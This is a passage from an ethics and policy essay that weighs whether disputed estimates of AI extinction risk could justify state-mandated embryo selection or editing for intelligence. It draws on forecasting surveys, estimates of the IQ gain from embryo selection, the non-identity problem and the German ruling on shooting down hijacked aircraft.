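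A single public event can also shift people's estimates. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who heads the institute where Benson-Tilsen used to work, argued at Harvard that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and a moderator then questioned him with counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares 2026) compared the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after. The median estimate rose from the 40–60% bracket to the 60–80% bracket. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised it. People who attend such a talk are hardly typical, and they were answering on the assumption that AI companies would go largely unimpeded. Still, after about an hour, the newcomers had also become more confident.

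Long discussion changes people's forecasts much less when they have already made up their minds. In April and May 2023, the tournament's organizers brought together 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for the facts that divided them. The median sceptic's estimate of the probability of extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried expert's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried experts started from what has happened to other large animals wherever humans arrived.

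The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the organizers asked about the next thousand years and included a wider range of bad outcomes, such as a collapse in population or well-being. The sceptics then put the probability at 30% and the worried experts at 40%. The case for enhancement needs the claim that AI will destroy humanity soon, which the sceptics doubted even though they were not confident that AI would turn out well.

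The agreement among AI systems therefore looks suspicious. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 survey's broad question. The median answer was 10%, and nine models in ten answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave somewhat higher figures. Kauk does not regard the answers as independent judgments, since they probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls. The models' explanations mentioned surveys, forecasters, experts or the like 18% of the time. Adding the models' answers to a poll of humans would largely mean counting the same human opinions twice.

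### Why skill at forecasting settles little

We can try to choose between 0.4% and 25% by checking who forecasts better, since 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall. Experts did better on AI, though neither group did well. Across four tests of AI ability, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

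The pattern has continued since. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts against events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024 the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. It seems to have solved one in September 2026. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, adds that AI forecasting systems now equal the best humans on ordinary questions but have also underestimated AI progress. Earlier that summer, the leading human and machine forecasters had given the mathematics result a 5% chance of happening within the year.

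Some forecasters were close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts with results on several benchmarks for 2025. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Others expected faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own alarming scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

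The superforecasters' 0.38% is probably too low, but by less than it might seem. The chance of an AI catastrophe is the chance that very powerful AI arrives multiplied by the chance that it then proves catastrophic, and the errors Todd describes concern how fast AI advances. When the tournament's organizers asked superforecasters to assume that AGI or something equally transformative would arrive by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled, to about 1%. They were badly wrong about the speed of AI progress, but allowing for that still leaves their estimate far below 25%. They differ from the worried experts mostly in their view of what powerful AI would do and how well society would respond.

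Nobody has much of a record of predicting AI's effects on the world. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, so misjudging AI's capabilities did not necessarily mean misjudging its effects. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were about as worried as the rest.

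More time will not fully solve this problem. Checking whether someone's 0.4% estimates are sound requires hundreds of comparable forecasts, and there is only one human species. Anyone alive in 2100 to check the forecasts will see that extinction did not happen, so the person who said 0.4% will look more accurate than the person who said 25%, regardless of who judged the danger better. The organizers could not wait that long to reward accuracy, so on the distant questions they rewarded participants for predicting other forecasters' answers, which a person could do well by knowing the range of current opinion.

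None of these surveys asked how far enhancement would lower the danger, so even a perfectly reliable baseline would leave the risk reduction unknown. The panel's estimates of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress seem the nearest substitute, but they don't show that slowing AI down would remove eight points of risk. Alexander illustrates the problem with an economy that does badly after one party wins an election. The party may have won because the economy was already failing. Similarly, a world where AI advances slowly may have stricter governments or a broken supply of computer chips, and those conditions could themselves lower the risk. The argument for enhancement needs a forecast of what would happen if one thing changed and everything else stayed the same. AI systems that the forecasting institute tested about a year ago did significantly worse on conditional questions than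 on ordinary ones, and causal questions are harder still.

### Four ways to act on a disputed number

Governments often have to act before experts agree, so they need some rule for using disputed estimates. Suppose three advisers put the chance that AGI would kill everyone, if nobody has solved alignment, at 0.4%, 5% and 25%. The illustrative programme in the last section had about a 1 in 500 chance of preventing a catastrophe, assuming that such an AGI always kills everyone. If that chance shrinks in proportion to the advisers' estimates, it becomes about 1 in 130,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2,000. With eight billion people alive, those chances are equal to about 60,000, 770,000 and 3.9 million expected lives saved.

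**Taking the average** is the obvious rule. The mean of the three estimates is about 10%, which gives the programme a chance of 1 in 5,000. There is good evidence for pooling opinions in general, since the median forecast on the tournament's resolved questions was much more accurate than a typical individual's. The mean also gives weight to high estimates, which is sensible when the stakes are this large. But the result depends on the type of average. The median of the same three numbers is 5%, and their geometric mean, which suits quantities that differ by multiples, is under 4%. The result also depends on who is included. Adding a second adviser from the AI safety summit who also says 25% would raise the mean to 14% without any new evidence about AI.

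Averaging also has a moral weakness. A charity that funds many projects can expect its overestimates and underestimates to partly cancel out. But if the state compels a woman to undergo IVF because of an overestimate, she is harmed by that one error, and no later underestimate compensates her.

A more cautious government could act only on the lowest credible estimate. At 0.4%, the expected deaths would still number 32 million, which is plenty to justify safety research or inspections of AI companies. The rule is appealing because it avoids the dispute over which estimate is right. A measure that is justified at 0.4% is also justified at 5% and 25%, so people whose rights it limits cannot complain that officials listened to alarmists. The government would have to justify the enhancement programme by its figure of 1 in 130,000.

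The rule's outcome depends on who counts as "credible", and somebody has to decide whom to exclude. The sceptics in the eight-week debate ended with an estimate of 0.12%. Among the superforecasters in the tournament, the highest estimate of extinction from AI was about 100 billion times the lowest, even not counting those who answered zero. The rule also gives a veto to the least worried forecasters, and everyone else bears the consequences if they are wrong. In this field, they are often the people who expected AI to advance most slowly.

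The precautionary principle supports the opposite conclusion. Governments adopted a version of it in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. All three estimates meet that condition, so it matters much less which is right. One participant in the eight-week debate saw no reason for policy to depend on whether the chance of losing most of humanity was 1% or 25%. The principle was designed for dangers whose probabilities can't be reliably estimated, and the surveys suggest that AI is one of them.

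The precautionary principle supports enhancement much less than it seems to. The Rio text removes one excuse for delay, but it does not justify every measure against a grave danger. A programme with at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of working may not be cost-effective, even before anyone's rights are considered. Stronger versions of the principle call for action wherever serious harm is possible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that these versions forbid every option, because inaction and action both carry risks. Heritable changes are hard to reverse, and enhanced people might speed up AGI, so a strong version would prohibit enhancement as well as dangerous AI development. It also sets no minimum probability for action, which leaves it exposed to Pascal's mugging, and governments have acted on false alarms before. The burden of precaution usually falls first on whoever creates the hazard,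 which for AI means the companies building it, long before prospective parents.

The remaining rule is to **demand firmer evidence for graver infringements**, and American courts apply something like it. Most civil claims succeed if they are more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court chose a standard between the two, "clear and convincing" evidence, for committing people indefinitely to a mental hospital against their will. The justices considered the ordinary civil standard too weak when someone's liberty was at stake, and doubted that psychiatric evidence could ever meet the criminal one.

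This rule separates the size of a risk from the quality of the evidence for it. A surgeon who knows from thousands of operations that one patient in 20 dies has firm evidence of a 5% risk, while a survey with a median of 5% and answers from 0% to 70% is weak evidence of the same risk. Judging by the surveys, the danger is probably more likely than not to exceed 0.4%, since every group except the superforecasters gave a median well above that for extinction or something comparable. It is about as likely as not to exceed 5%. The claim that it reaches 25% would fail even the weakest standard, because fewer than half of the AI researchers who answered the broad question in 2023 put the risk at 10% or more.

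To compel anyone, a state would also need clear and convincing evidence that compulsion would lower the risk. There is no such evidence, and enhancement itself might not lower the risk, so a mandate fails this test whichever adviser is right. The comparison with commitment also favors the state, because a patient can go home once they stop being dangerous, but the edits to a child's genome can't be undone.

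Worried experts can reply that an unprecedented disaster has no record of past cases, so a government that insists on firm evidence of extinction may wait until it is too late to prevent it. Waiting a few years may not help much either. The participants in the eight-week debate looked for developments by 2030 that would bring their views closer together, and expected one of the best they found to close only about 5% of the gap. This would be a strong objection to a rule that required firm evidence for everything. If the rule instead requires more evidence for worse infringements, a government can inspect AI companies or pay for safety research on the evidence it has. And a couple who want to choose among their own embryos do not need a forecast of catastrophe to justify doing so, unless choosing wrongs somebody.

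## An embryo selected for predicted intelligence: is anyone's right infringed?

Suppose a couple has ten healthy frozen embryos and buys a predicted intelligence score for each. They ask the doctor to implant the embryo with the highest score, and they have a healthy daughter. Nobody forced them, and they were not thinking about AI. Whether they wronged anyone depends partly on how well the score predicts intelligence.

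### What the couple bought

At least two American companies sold such scores in 2026. One of them, Nucleus Genomics, charges about $6,000 for up to 20 embryos, on top of the cost of IVF (Komando, 2026). The couple sends in the embryos' DNA data. The company's software reads more than seven million positions in each genome, compares them with patterns from over a million people, and returns predictions for disease, eye colour and IQ. Its rival Herasight sells an IQ predictor, and using it to choose an embryo adds six to nine points, according to the blog post *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*.

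Nucleus advertises a larger number, which Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* gives as a projected difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos. That is the difference between the highest and lowest predictions. A couple without scores would have picked more or less at random with respect to IQ, so their gain from using scores is the difference between the highest and the average, which is about half as much. Komando mentions an outside analysis that put the gain closer to 5 points.

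Anyone can check these claims with a short formula:

expected gain = *i*(*n*) × 15 × *r* / √2

Here *i*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). For ten draws it is 1.54. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and *r* is the correlation between the score and IQ, which would be 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. The formula divides by √2 because embryos from the same parents have half the genetic variance of the population. With ten embryos and an *r* of 0.4, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × 0.4 / 1.41, or about 6.5 points.

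| Embryos | Gain if *r* = 0.2 | Gain if *r* = 0.3 | Gain if *r* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 points | 1.8 points | 2.4 points |
| 5 | 2.5 points | 3.7 points | 4.9 points |
| 10 | 3.3 points | 4.9 points | 6.5 points |
| 20 | 4.0 points | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |

The 2019 estimate of 2.5 points from five embryos fits an *r* of 0.2. Nucleus's 14.3 points would require an *r* of about 0.44.

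Critics of the business get similar results. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* describes a simulation of 100,000 families in which choosing from ten embryos gained about 6 IQ points. The essay treats this as a ceiling because the simulation assumes a perfect polygenic score built from common genetic variants. A large study of siblings had found that these variants explain 14% of the variation in IQ. The scores available when the essay appeared explained only 4.9%, which works out to a gain of 3.6 points.

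Commercial scores have since come close to that ceiling. The developers of one tested it on 4,642 pairs of British siblings and found a correlation of 0.36 with a short reasoning test, or 0.46 after correcting for how imprecisely 13 questions measure intelligence. Those correlations imply gains of 5.8 and 7.4 points. Outsiders cannot fully verify the result because the scoring method is secret, but it is close enough to the critic's ceiling to be believable. The two sides disagree more about whether six points is a lot. According to the essay, a person's IQ score typically changes by 8 points when they retake the test a month later.

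### Why the gain may be smaller

The formula assumes the couple has ten usable embryos and that the top-ranked one becomes their child. The essay calls ten healthy embryos "quite optimistic". The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) warns that many IVF cycles produce too few embryos for ranking to matter much, and that the top-ranked embryo may not lead to a birth. If each transfer has a 50% chance of producing a baby and the couple transfers the embryos in ranked order, their expected gain drops from 6.5 points to 4.7.

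The correlation also has to come from comparing siblings. Among unrelated people, a genetic score can predict IQ partly because parents who pass on certain genes also tend to provide certain homes, which doesn't help a couple choose between embryos that would grow up in the same home. Ancestry matters too, because most of the data come from people of European descent. The commercial score tested on British siblings kept only about two-thirds of its strength among African American children, which would reduce 6.5 points to 4.3. And if the couple also wants a low risk of heart disease, they may not prefer the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.

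Even the full 6.5 points is only an average. Siblings' IQs usually differ by about 12 points, so the couple's daughter would outscore a randomly chosen sibling only about two times in three. In September 2026 the US advertising industry's watchdog found that Nucleus had overstated its accuracy, including for IQ, and recommended that it change its ad claims. The company said it would appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026).

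Benson-Tilsen's target of 175 is 75 points above average, but even choosing among a thousand embryos with an *r* of 0.4 would gain only about 14. Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly sees the number of embryos as a key bottleneck and wants to remove it by making eggs and sperm from other cells, according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*.

### A daughter who would not otherwise exist

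If the couple had not bought the scores, the doctor would probably have implanted one of the other nine embryos, and this daughter would never have lived. Harming someone usually means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been. She has a good life and would otherwise have had none, so it is hard to see how the choice harmed her.

This is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit put in its best-known form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He concluded that an adequate theory of what people owe to future generations "will not take a person-affecting form" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*). On a person-affecting theory, an act can be wrong only if it is bad for somebody. Such a theory would make it hard to object even if the couple had deliberately chosen an embryo with a serious but bearable illness.

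Embryo freezing complicates the case slightly. If the couple planned to have several children, they might have used the same embryo two years later had they not chosen it first. Their choice would then have affected when she was born rather than whether she was born. Being born earlier, as the eldest, hardly violates her rights.

Anyone who believes that an embryo has a right to life will object if the couple discards the nine they did not choose. But that is an objection to making more embryos than a couple will use, which IVF clinics did long before anyone sold IQ predictions. Choosing by predicted IQ changes which embryos go unused, and it increases their number only if the couple creates extra embryos to have more to choose from.

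### Can she have a complaint anyway?

Many philosophers find Parfit's non-identity problem frustrating, because parents who conceive a child carelessly do seem to wrong that child. Several have tried to explain how someone can have a complaint about the choice that brought them into existence. They mostly had illness and deprivation in mind, so a healthy child selected for a high predicted intelligence score is a hard test for their theories.

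James Woodward argued in *The Non-Identity Problem* (1986) that people can violate someone's rights without making that person worse off. Suppose an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone on board. The refusal saved his life, but the airline still wronged him. Woodward thought it similarly wrong to create a child whose rights one knows nobody will be able to fulfil, just as it is wrong to make a promise one knows one cannot keep. This argument is persuasive for a child born into slavery. But the couple's daughter has rights to care, education and protection, and her parents can provide all of them. She could complain only if she had a right not to have been selected, and if that right had been respected, she would most likely never have existed.

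Elizabeth Harman's *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* (2004) argues that causing someone pain, disease or early death harms them, whether or not they would have been better off otherwise. The value of being alive does not automatically excuse the harm, particularly if the parents could have had a different child without it. A healthy daughter has not been harmed in this way. Many genes affect more than one trait, however, and she might have a complaint if the genes that raised her score had also made her ill. The developers of the commercial score looked for such side effects in 20 psychological traits and found that higher scores mostly went with better outcomes, including fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder. If she did become ill, she would struggle to prove that the choice of embryo caused it.

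In *Who Can Be Wronged?* (2003), Rahul Kumar argues that whether we wrong people depends on how we regard them. Parents owe consideration to whoever turns out to be their child. If they decide without it, they wrong that child, even if the result is good and even if a more careful decision would have produced somebody else. Kumar's theory is the most promising of the three for this case because it does not require that the daughter suffered. But her parents used the score because they wanted her to do well in life. They would have failed to give her due consideration if they had selected for a few IQ points while ignoring a strong sign of severe disease.

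Kumar's theory also creates a difficulty for the AI argument. The couple could instead have picked the same embryo because they wanted a child who might solve alignment. Benson-Tilsen concedes that a child wanted for the sake of humanity is to some extent being used. Parents have always had children for mixed reasons, including to inherit a farm or to donate bone marrow to a sick sibling, and most people forgive this if the parents also love the child for her own sake. If this couple did not, they would have wronged her by choosing her for the reason the AI argument gave them.

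Parfit gave up looking for a victim. He thought that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than those who could have lived instead. On this impersonal view, parents can act wrongly without wronging anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that some impersonal theories lead to the "repugnant conclusion", that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one that flourishes. If higher intelligence tends to improve a life, the impersonal view favours the embryo the couple chose, and Savulescu's duty to select the best child rests on a similar thought. Even if their choice were wrong in this impersonal sense, it would not violate anyone's rights, so a large enough benefit could outweigh the wrong.

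### Does editing change a person or replace one?

Editing an embryo seems to avoid Parfit's problem because it alters something that already exists. The person who grows from the embryo can apparently say that she would have been healthier, or less healthy, if scientists had left her genome alone, which would give her a complaint when an edit goes wrong.

Robert Sparrow doubts that editing will work this way in practice. In *Human Germline Genome Editing* (2022), he argues that clinics will create several embryos, edit them, test them and implant the best one. Couples who edit will therefore also be selecting, and without the editing they would usually have had a different child. Thomas Douglas and Katrien Devolder reach a compatible conclusion in *Gene Editing, Identity and Benefit* (2022). They accept that editing can benefit a particular child, but only if the same child would have been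 born without it. The disagreement with people who think editing plainly helps or harms an existing individual is thus largely about how clinics will behave.

The embryo research of 2026 supports Sparrow. Egli's team at Columbia, which included Nathan Treff of Nucleus, targeted the cholesterol gene PCSK9 and the HBG genes, which control the form of haemoglobin that a fetus makes. Reason reports that many of the embryos became mosaics, in which some cells carry the edit and others do not. A clinic using this method would have to make several embryos and discard the mosaics. It could not easily choose an embryo first and then edit it, because the edit is made when the embryo is a single cell and has no cells to spare for testing.

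Suppose that the clinic's tests miss an editing mistake and the child has a damaged heart. If Sparrow is right about clinics, the child would probably not exist without the editing programme, but it would be absurd for the clinic to offer that as its defence. The theories that found nothing wrong in the healthy daughter's case can object in this one. Harman can count the heart condition as a harm, and Kumar can say that the clinic took too little care with whoever was going to be born. The clinic could also have implanted the same embryo unedited. The edit left the child worse off than that option would have, even if no clinic would have chosen it.

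The risk of damaging an embryo's DNA by editing it is smaller than it was. When Egli's group used the older CRISPR method on embryos in 2020, only about half repaired the targeted gene properly. In others, the cut led to the loss of long stretches of DNA or a whole chromosome, which Egli described as "absolutely catastrophic". Base editing changed the intended genes without that kind of damage. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Origin Genomics, the New York startup Cathy Tie founded to edit disease genes, is still testing its method on cells.

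Raising intelligence would take many more edits than preventing one disease, and each edit adds risk. If every edit independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious damage, a hundred edits would damage about one child in ten. At 1 in 100, they would damage nearly two in three. Anomaly told SynBioBeta that editing many sites at once "may be quite a few years away". Any damage could also pass to the child's descendants, who would have had no say in it. So the method that might one day produce the very large gains the AI argument depends on is also the one most likely to give somebody a serious complaint.

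### The child's open future

Feinberg counted the right to an open future among the "rights in trust", which adults have to protect until the child is old enough to use them. Someone who sterilizes a baby girl violates her right to have children, even though she won't want any for decades. Selecting an embryo for six extra IQ points doesn't do anything similar, because the extra points don't close off any career, faith or way of life. A choice that did close some off, such as selecting for deafness, would be open to Feinberg's objection, but the non-identity problem would return, because the same child could not have had a more open future.

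Parents are more likely to narrow a child's future after she is born. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine worries that they may encourage or restrict her activities based on her genetic scores, against her wishes. A daughter whose parents cancel her music lessons because the report predicted she would be a mathematician has an ordinary complaint. She already exists and they could have raised her differently, so Parfit's problem does not arise. Parents who were counting on her to save the world would be strongly tempted to steer her in this way.

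In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), Habermas argues that people need to see themselves as authoring their own lives, and that a genetic plan made by someone else interferes with this. He would allow parents to prevent serious disease because they can presume that the child would agree, but he does not think they can presume her agreement to their ambitions for her. One objection is that nobody chooses their own genome, and a person can resent a body she got by chance just as much as one that others planned. Habermas answers that a genome produced by chance does not reflect anyone's plans for her.

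The objection applies more strongly to editing than to selection. Editors would write part of a child's genome to their own specification, whereas the couple picked one of ten genetic combinations that chance had already produced. Habermas was uneasy about embryo selection too, and a daughter who learns about her score might reasonably feel pressure to live up to it. Piano lessons and ambitious schools can create similar pressure. This is a reason for her parents to be careful about what they tell her, but it is a weak basis for a right that would have prevented her birth.

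### The complaints that remain

If the daughter is healthy and her parents let her lead her own life, she has no complaint strong enough to need overriding. The couple may therefore go ahead whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.4%, 25% or zero. People can still think the test a waste of money, or dislike a society in which many couples buy it. The AI argument was meant to override objections based on rights, so it matters only if somebody else has a claim or the technique is riskier than picking an embryo.

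Risky editing is the clearest example, because it can injure the child. The woman undergoing IVF also has a claim, and hers does not depend on any puzzle about identity. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine fears that people will go through repeated cycles in search of a better-ranked embryo, and says that doing IVF solely for such testing raises ethical concerns. Going from ten embryos to 20 would add about 1.4 IQ points and might require another round of hormone injections and egg retrieval. She may decide that this is worth it, but if an advertisement has led her to expect 14 points, her consent rests on a false belief, and whoever misled her has wronged her.

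The couple's later children may also have a grievance. The society points out that parents who implant their embryos in order of rank may come to see younger siblings as inferior. With ten embryos and an *r* of 0.4, the expected difference between the first and the second is only 2.3 points, far too small to notice in a child, but the parents will know the ranking. People outside the family object to the competition. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) observes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot, and *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) accuses screening companies of pressuring parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. This worry about the market's direction is reasonable, but like the fear of a genetic upper class, it is hard to turn into a right against one couple. Most countries allow parents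 to buy private tuition, which might give a child as large an advantage.

If a government had ordered the couple to use IVF and implant the top-ranked embryo, the parents, and especially the mother, would have strong grounds for complaint. The same healthy daughter might still have been born, and she would have no more to complain about than before.

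## The German ruling on hijacked aircraft: when rights yield, and what uncertainty changes

If a state ordered women to use IVF for humanity's sake, it would need to explain when a right as strong as theirs gives way. Courts rarely have to answer that question, because governments seldom ask in advance for permission to sacrifice innocent people. Germany's parliament did something close to this after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

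In January 2003 an armed man seized a small aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to fly into the headquarters of the European Central Bank. Police evacuated the city centre. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone, and he later landed without resisting arrest. Two years later a new Aviation Security Act allowed the defence minister to have the air force shoot down an aircraft if the circumstances showed that someone meant to use it to kill people and if nothing else could prevent the attack. Pilots first had to try warnings, diversion and warning shots. Six people who often flew complained that the law let the state kill the victims of a crime. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared the provision void.

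### Dignity, and who has to bear the doubt

Part of the reasoning concerned the division of powers. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, lets the armed forces help in disasters but not use military weapons when they do. This conflict with the Basic Law was enough to void the provision, but the judges also considered whether any law of this kind could be acceptable.

The Basic Law permits parliament to limit the right to life by statute if the statute respects human dignity. The court has long held that dignity forbids treating anyone as a "mere object" of the state. The passengers and crew of a hijacked plane cannot escape the hijackers or the air force. The court reasoned that if the state kills them to protect people on the ground, it alone decides that they will die and uses their deaths to save others. The judges gave no weight to how many people were on the ground.

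The judges also rejected several arguments against this conclusion. They called the idea that passengers consent to such a death by boarding "an entirely preposterous fiction". They held that passengers with minutes to live have the same dignity as anyone else, and that the state must protect the people in the target building but may use only constitutional means to do so.

It is doubtful that shooting down the plane uses the passengers. Their deaths do nothing to stop it, and the air force would fire at the same plane if it carried no passengers. Philosophers who accept the doctrine of double effect, which treats intended harm as worse than merely foreseen harm, could classify these deaths as a side effect. Compulsory IVF could not be defended this way, because the state would need the woman's body to get the child. In that respect, the court's reasoning fits her case better than the one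 it decided, although compulsory IVF is much less grave than killing.

Much of the evidence was about how little anyone would know when deciding whether to shoot. The pilots' association, Vereinigung Cockpit, told the court that fighters cannot safely get close enough to see much and that the hijackers' aims would usually remain speculative to the end. It also warned that shooting in time would mean accepting from the start that it might be unnecessary (Federal Constitutional Court, 2006, in an older and fuller English translation). A cabin crew union said that the situation on board could change within seconds. The judges noted that planes cross Germany quickly, which leaves little time for a decision that has to involve many people.

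The court's argument from dignity applies even if everybody knows exactly where the plane is going, though the court said that killing the passengers under such a law was inconceivable "especially when such uncertainties exist". The judges treated doubt differently where only suspected attackers were on board. Suspects can remove the doubt by turning away or landing, so they bear the risk of a mistake. The court saw no objection from dignity to shooting down their plane, and struck down that part of the law only because the federal parliament lacked the power to pass it.

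This distinction gives another reason to put the burden of precaution on AI companies before putting it on prospective parents. A company that alarms people can slow down or let inspectors in, but a woman of childbearing age can do nothing to show that AI is safe.

The court did not decide whether individuals must sacrifice their lives when nothing else can protect the political community from an attack meant to destroy it, as some legal scholars argue. The judges said they did not need to, because the Act dealt with accidents and crimes that did not threaten the state's existence, even when the motives were political. They also confined their ruling to situations outside war, and did not say how criminal law should treat a minister who gave the order anyway. An AI catastrophe would end the German state, but the undecided question concerns deliberate attacks in which the sacrifice is the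 only possible protection. A programme to raise cleverer children would not be the only possible protection against an AI catastrophe.

### How many lives are enough?

Many people would disagree with the court if the plane carried a bomb that could kill five million. Robert Nozick, who built a political philosophy on individual rights, left open in a footnote whether those rights may be violated to avert "catastrophic moral horror". Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, remarks that Nozick comes close to retracting the absolutism he endorses elsewhere. The legal philosopher Michael Moore went further, holding that one may torture an innocent person to prevent the destruction of a city.

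The legal scholars Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina proposed writing the threshold as a function, so that economists could include constraints in their calculations. Let *s* be the number of innocent people an act kills and *b* the number it saves. A fixed threshold permits the act if

*b* − *s* > *K*,

and a multiplying threshold permits it if

*b* > *m* × *s*.

Suppose a plane with 100 innocent people on board is heading for a tower with 5,000 people in it, and ignore that the passengers would die anyway. Under the fixed threshold with *K* at 1,000, the air force may shoot the plane down, because the net gain is 4,900 lives. Under the multiplying threshold with *m* at 100, it may not, because it would have to save more than 10,000 people. The choice between the thresholds matters most for policies with many victims, because each further victim raises the number of lives the state has to save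 by one under the fixed threshold and by a hundred under the multiplying one.

D'Alessandro's *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* describes a related position, moderate deontology, in which constraints have no threshold at which they stop applying. Reasons against harming people are much stronger than reasons for benefiting them, but not infinitely so. It is therefore wrong to kill one person to save another, but it may be acceptable to kill one to save a million.

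Larry Alexander objects that thresholds are arbitrary, and the problem is more basic than why the number should be 1,000 rather than 900. If constraints exist because people are not resources for others to use, it is hard to see why people should become resources once enough others are in danger. Someone who agrees with the German court that shooting down the plane treats the passengers as mere objects, even to save 5,000 lives, cannot easily say that it no longer does so when five million lives are at stake.

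Moore compared the worry about numbers to asking how many stones make a heap. Nobody can name the number, but heaps still exist. The law also draws lines that could have been slightly different, such as the voting age. This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds have no exact location, but it does not explain why a constraint should ever yield. A better explanation is that both reasons, to prevent deaths and not to wrong the passengers, apply whatever the number. At five million deaths on the ground, shooting down the plane still wrongs the passengers, but the reason to prevent those deaths has become stronger than the reason not to wrong them. This fits Thomson's view that a justified infringement leaves something owed.

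The drawback of this explanation is that it turns a constraint into a very important consideration that can still be outweighed, and consequentialists can treat rights that way too. Amartya Sen, for example, proposed ways of judging outcomes that count the violation of rights as bad in itself. A threshold deontologist may not mind the resemblance so long as only rare and obvious emergencies pass the threshold, but it becomes a serious problem if the emergency is permanent and merely possible.

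### When nobody knows whether an act is a wrong

People can be uncertain whether an act would wrong anyone or whether it would do any good. Philosophers have written more about the first kind of uncertainty, but their answers also affect how one should treat an uncertain benefit.

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, describe a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody knows whether the skier is doing it on purpose. Suppose morality absolutely forbids killing the innocent, and a skier who is unaware of the danger counts as innocent. How likely must it be that the skier is guilty before anyone may shoot?

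Huemer considers three rules for when a chance of innocence forbids the shot. A rule that forbids it given any chance of innocence would lead to forbidding almost everything, because nearly every act might turn out to be a wrong, if only by breaking a forgotten promise. Forbidding it only when innocence is certain would make the ban useless, because almost nothing is certain. The remaining option is a cut-off, such as allowing the shot if the chance of innocence is below 5%. Under that rule, if two skiers on different slopes each threaten ten people and each has a 4% chance of being innocent, one may shoot either of them. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, so one may not shoot both. Two acts that are each permissible, whatever else the person does, are therefore impermissible together.

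The cut-off works even less well when applied to a person's whole series of acts. Over millions of trials, even a very careful country will punish somebody innocent, so the cut-off would forbid criminal courts. If jurors had to count only the risks they had taken themselves, the standard of proof would depend on who was on the jury. A jury that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty in its next case, where a new jury would need 95%. D'Alessandro adds that a cut-off gives no guidance when every option exceeds it, although causing a thousand deaths is obviously better than causing human extinction.

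In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) answer that constraints protect people one at a time. Each skier can object to being shot, but a 4% chance of innocence may be too low for the objection to succeed. Neither skier can object to the 7.8% chance that at least one of them is innocent, because that is not the risk to either one. Courts are acceptable for the same reason. They almost certainly punish someone innocent every year, but they impose only a small risk on any particular person.

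This works for courts but fails elsewhere. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a just war, and save far more people than he kills, by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. The soldier could also end the war by having a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If the cut-off is 10% and we consider individuals one at a time, he may not shoot the man but may destroy the city, because no inhabitant faces a risk above 10%. *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (Tenenbaum 2017) gives a more everyday example, in which driving to the shops would release a virus that is almost certain to kill one person somewhere on earth. Each individual's risk is about 1 in 7 billion, but it would still be wrong to make the trip to buy running shoes.

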